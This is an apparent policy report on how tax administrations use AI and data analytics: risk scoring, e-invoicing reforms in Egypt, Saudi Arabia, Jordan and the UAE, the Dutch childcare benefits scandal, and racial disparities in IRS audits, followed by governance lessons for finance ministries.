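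Tax administrations often use AI in detection to pick out cases from material that officials could never read in full. Greece searches satellite images for undeclared swimming pools, according to the OECD's *AI in Government*. France compares aerial photographs with property declarations, and officials review the mismatches before acting. Italy has a tool that draws companies as points and the transactions between them as lines, so investigators can spot the chains typical of VAT fraud across EU borders.

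Tax administrations also use risk assessment to help select audits. Austria's analytics centre examines millions of cases a year and guides checks on new returns and audits of old ones. The OECD's description doesn't include how often auditors follow the centre's advice. In the Senegalese trial of audit selection, auditors' use of such advice was a weak point.

The share of tax administrations with virtual assistants rose from 34.5 percent in 2018 to 70.7 percent in 2023, according to the OECD's *Services* (2025). Many of these assistants do not use AI, since a chatbot can match keywords to prepared answers. The table above implies that only 43 percent of Forum members had an assistant that used AI. Contacts through chatbots and similar tools rose from 11 million to 89 million in the 34 countries with data, yet phone calls barely fell, from 293 million in 2014 to 289 million in 2023 in a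 slightly different group of 37. Singapore credits its chatbot, which uses large language models, with saving taxpayers more than 11,000 hours in a year, though this does not directly raise revenue.

Revenue forecasting can easily be counted as AI even when it involves none. The OECD reports that 63.8 percent of the administrations that use big data (very large datasets), or 30 of the 54 members, use it to forecast revenue. But a forecaster can analyse millions of invoices with ordinary regression. A better forecast also helps a finance ministry plan its borrowing, but does not increase what taxpayers pay.

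Refund checks can protect revenue more directly, since a false VAT refund claim takes money out of the treasury. They also matter to honest firms, which need their refunds quickly. China's tax authority runs 59 risk models on firms with VAT credits and fills in over 85 percent of the data on their refund applications. Officials check medium-risk and high-risk claims further and use confirmed fraud to update the risk indicators. They also make random spot checks, which can reveal kinds of fraud that the models miss. The OECD calls the system data-driven rather than AI and gives no figure for the money it has saved.

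### Measured results

Most of the published results measure time or accuracy. Japan's tax agency uses a model to predict when people with unpaid tax are likely to answer the phone. According to the OECD, the response rate between July 2023 and June 2024 was 8.6 percentage points higher than without AI. That is a useful gain for a call centre, but a person who answers may still not pay. The OECD doesn't explain how the agency chose the calls it compared, so easier cases could account for part of the difference.

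Hanna Lee, a tax adviser at the OECD, said that AI had cut the time some authorities spend tracking VAT non-compliance from nine months to three, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Slashes VAT Non-Compliance Tracking Time, OECD Official Says* (2026). If an authority's existing staff then pursued three times as many cases, revenue might rise considerably. If the authority cut staff instead, the gain would be lower collection costs.

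According to OECD figures, between 2014 and 2023, while AI use spread, the share of audits that led to a correction stayed about the same and the additional tax that auditors demanded fell significantly. The OECD suggests that taxpayers may have become more honest because they know how much data the authorities hold. This is plausible, and it would mean that audit results understate the benefit of better data. But 60 percent of administrations also reported falling staff numbers, so the additional tax may have fallen because there were fewer auditors.

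### Four Arab tax authorities

Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates have put e-invoicing at the centre of their reforms. E-invoicing supplies data that AI could analyse later, but the basic system does not need AI.

Egypt began with large companies in November 2020 and extended the system to other firms over the next few years. Its finance ministry reported that tax revenue rose by about 35 percent in the fiscal year to June 2025, to roughly 2.2 trillion Egyptian pounds. That figure compares cash receipts with the previous year's and is not adjusted for inflation. Consumer prices were on average about 21 percent higher, so the real increase was about 12 percent (1.35 ÷ 1.21). The economy also grew by more than 4 percent, so real receipts outpaced it by about 7 percent.

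That remaining increase is substantial, but other things changed too. The pound had lost more than a third of its value against the dollar in March 2024, which raised the value in pounds of imports subject to customs duty and VAT. In early 2025 the government also let taxpayers file or correct old returns without penalties. Egyptian officials have announced plans to use AI to select risky returns, but the 35 percent figure does not isolate the effect of AI, or even of e-invoicing.

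In Saudi Arabia, firms have had to issue electronic invoices since December 2021. Since January 2023, the Zakat, Tax and Customs Authority has been connecting firms' billing systems to its own, starting with the largest firms. When one business sells to another, the authority must clear the invoice before the seller sends it to the buyer. For sales to consumers, the seller has 24 hours to report the invoice. The authority has also promoted AI for analysing risk. The VAT rate tripled 17 months before the first stage of e-invoicing, so a comparison of revenue in 2020 and 2022 would also reflect that increase.

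Jordan relies on buyers to make sellers comply. Since April 2025, its Income and Sales Tax Department has, as a rule, refused to let businesses deduct a purchase from their taxable income without an electronic invoice. A company taxed at 20 percent that buys goods for 1,000 dinars without an invoice pays 200 dinars more in income tax, so it has a strong reason to insist on one. The invoice gives the department a record of the seller's income. This should raise declared sales without any AI. Customers' demands similarly spread e-invoicing among firms in Peru.

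The UAE has yet to introduce most of its e-invoicing system. Under the timetable its finance ministry published in 2025, a pilot was to start in July 2026. Companies with annual revenue of at least 50 million dirhams must use e-invoicing from January 2027, and smaller ones from July 2027. Any rise in UAE tax revenue so far must therefore have causes other than e-invoicing. The government's two-year plan for agentic AI is also too recent to explain it.

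Of these reforms, only e-invoicing in Egypt and Saudi Arabia came early enough to affect the result of the AMF's study.

### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority also paid out childcare benefits, and from 2013 its benefits department used a risk model to decide which applications to check. The model learned from earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. It gave each new application a score, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand.

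One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found that the department did not need this information to assess risk, and that using it was unlawful and discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, the officials who checked the applications saw a high score but not the reasons for it, so they could not tell whether a missing document or the applicant's nationality had raised it.

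A check could ruin a family because of how the department recovered money. Parents received the benefit in advance and paid part of the childcare bill themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid their whole share, the department often reclaimed the full year's benefit. Suppose a family's childcare cost €15,000 and the state covered 80 percent, or €12,000, but the family could document only €14,700 of the cost. Under a proportionate calculation, it would keep 80 percent of €14,700, or €11,760, and repay €240. Under the all-or-nothing approach, it would have to repay the full €12,000.

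The model was only one cause of the scandal. A separate anti-fraud team pursued whole groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency, and the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. A model without the nationality indicator would have spread the checks more fairly, but a parent with a small gap in the paperwork could still have lost the entire childcare benefit.

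The department stopped using nationality in the model in October 2018 and abandoned the model in 2020. After a parliamentary inquiry, the Dutch government resigned in January 2021. It had promised at least €30,000 to each parent the department had wronged, and the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 such parents, so the minimum payments exceed €1.2 billion. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data and €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of about 270,000 people suspected of fraud. The government has since separated the benefits service from the tax authority and set up a public register of government algorithms.

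### Audit rates by race in the United States

The US tax agency, the IRS, does not record taxpayers' race, but Elzayn and colleagues estimated in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023) that it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. They used about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and some 780,000 audits.

The researchers could not observe race either, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then compared audit rates across these probabilities using two methods. Under assumptions that they could partly test, one method tends to underestimate the disparity and the other tends to overestimate it. The result is therefore a range, and even the lower figure is a large disparity.

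Much of the gap in audit rates between Black taxpayers and others came from audits of people who claimed the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-paid workers that depends partly on whether children live with them. The IRS mostly audits these claims by letter, which costs it little. Black taxpayers claim the credit more often, but this explains only a small part of the gap. Among people who claimed the credit, the IRS also audited Black taxpayers more often than others.

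Elzayn and colleagues used the IRS's random research audits to simulate other ways of selecting returns. When the simulation ranked taxpayers by how much tax they had likely underreported, Black taxpayers no longer faced higher audit rates. The disparity tended to grow when the goal was to avoid audits that find nothing, or to catch wrongly claimed credits rather than all unpaid tax. A small error on a simple claim is easy to predict and takes little work to prove, while larger sums are often hidden in business income, which takes a skilled auditor longer to examine.

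A fairer selection could therefore find more unpaid tax, but it would also need more expensive audits, so the IRS's choice of goal is a management decision rather than a technical detail. It also means that deleting race from the data, or never collecting it, does not guarantee equal treatment. The IRS had no race field to delete, although the Dutch department could have removed nationality from its data at any time.

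In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told senators that the agency's initial research supported the finding. In September he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce letter audits of the earned income credit and several similar credits, and that it was changing how it selected those cases. The agency lost about a quarter of its staff in the first half of 2025. With fewer skilled auditors, managers have a stronger incentive to return to cheap letter audits, so researchers would need to repeat the analysis on recent returns to find out whether the gap has narrowed.

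### What governance means in a tax office

Both cases happened in rich countries that score well on national ratings of governance. A finance minister who hears that governance matters for AI should therefore also check the tax office's own rules, starting with those on data. Dutch officials should have deleted data on dual nationality in 2014, but in 2018 their systems still held it for about 1.4 million people. A tax office can avoid this by listing every item of data a model uses, the law that permits its use, and the date it must be deleted. The OECD reports that 85 percent of its Forum's 54 members assess the quality of the data they receive and 76 percent have a framework for data ethics.

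Officials and taxpayers also need reasons they can check. If a tax authority tells an honest firm that its customers reported buying $1.5 million of goods from it but it declared only $1 million, the firm can respond, perhaps by showing that two customers recorded the same sale. A risk score of 0.87 gives the firm nothing specific to answer. Tax authorities can reasonably object to publishing their whole selection formula, because evaders would adapt to it, but they can still explain the specific discrepancy behind a demand for money.

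Human review protects taxpayers only if the reviewer has the time and authority to disagree with the model. In lecture notes, the law professor Byrnes warns that an authority can put a person at the end of an automated process with "no realistic ability to challenge the machine". An official who must clear 40 cases in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. To check whether the review is more than a formality, managers could track how often reviewers reject the model's suggestions and whether they catch known errors included in some cases.

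An appeal has to come early enough to prevent harm. Dutch parents could go to court, but many faced crippling debts long before the court changed its position. Suspending collection of disputed sums, at least for people on low incomes, would limit the damage from a wrong decision. AI may also speed up appeals. Brazil uses it to group similar tax appeals and suggest text to officials, to reduce a large backlog. Faster appeals would benefit taxpayers most if officials still read the unusual cases closely.

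Security becomes more important as e-invoicing expands, because it gives the tax authority a record of what firms charge and who their customers are. Nearly all Forum members control which employees can see data, 94 percent hire outsiders to test their systems, and 87 percent automatically detect unauthorised access. Without such detection, a tax authority may not notice an employee selling a company's invoices to a competitor, even if its systems keep out hackers.

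Staff skills are harder to judge from the surveys. About 85 percent of administrations say they have the people, skills and infrastructure to analyse big data, according to the OECD's *Welcome to the tech-enabled tax administration of the future* (2025). Yet in the same survey, only slightly more than a quarter have identified the skills that the whole organisation will need for its digital transformation. Stenbøg also lists a shortage of relevant skills among the main obstacles to AI in government. The 85 percent figure probably reflects the skills of specialist teams more than those of ordinary auditors.

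Spain's tax agency requires technical, business, security and legal staff to examine each AI project for problems such as poor data and bias. Any of them can block a project that fails the agency's ethical, legal or quality standards. Such a veto might well have stopped the Dutch nationality indicator. It would have been less useful against the American disparity, which researchers found only when they compared the results of audits across groups.

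According to Byrnes's summary, IMF guidance for senior tax and customs officials similarly treats adopting AI as a decision about operations and governance, and calls for legal and ethical analysis, an assessment of each use, a strategy and risk management. Most of this work comes before a system goes live. The Dutch and American cases suggest giving as much weight to regular checks afterwards, including who gets audited, how many decisions are overturned on appeal and what happens to the people affected. Such monitoring seems scarce, since Stenbøg lists weak monitoring and evaluation among the obstacles.

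In October 2026, the African Tax Administration Forum (ATAF), which has 45 member countries, and the non-profit Development Gateway announced a 12-month project funded by the Hewlett Foundation. They will survey the members' readiness for AI and work closely with three tax administrations on a strategy and a plan for carrying it out (Levanduski, 2026, *Unblocking Domestic Resource Mobilization through AI Tools*). The project covers governance, data, infrastructure, staff and strategy, much like the IMF's guidance. The announcement doesn't mention appeals or the reasons given to taxpayers, though the project could include them under responsible use.

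The announcement also cites an estimate by the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, that better governance in revenue collection could raise tax revenue in sub-Saharan Africa by almost five percentage points of GDP. This is about four times the gain IMF economists estimated from a major improvement in tax administration. The Brookings estimate covers anti-corruption and transparency measures in general, so it is not a forecast of the revenue AI will bring in.

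Unlike the national indexes, the African survey will measure the readiness of tax administrations themselves. Egypt belongs to ATAF, so the results should also interest Arab finance ministers. If ATAF repeated the survey after a few years, it could compare changes in readiness with each country's tax receipts.
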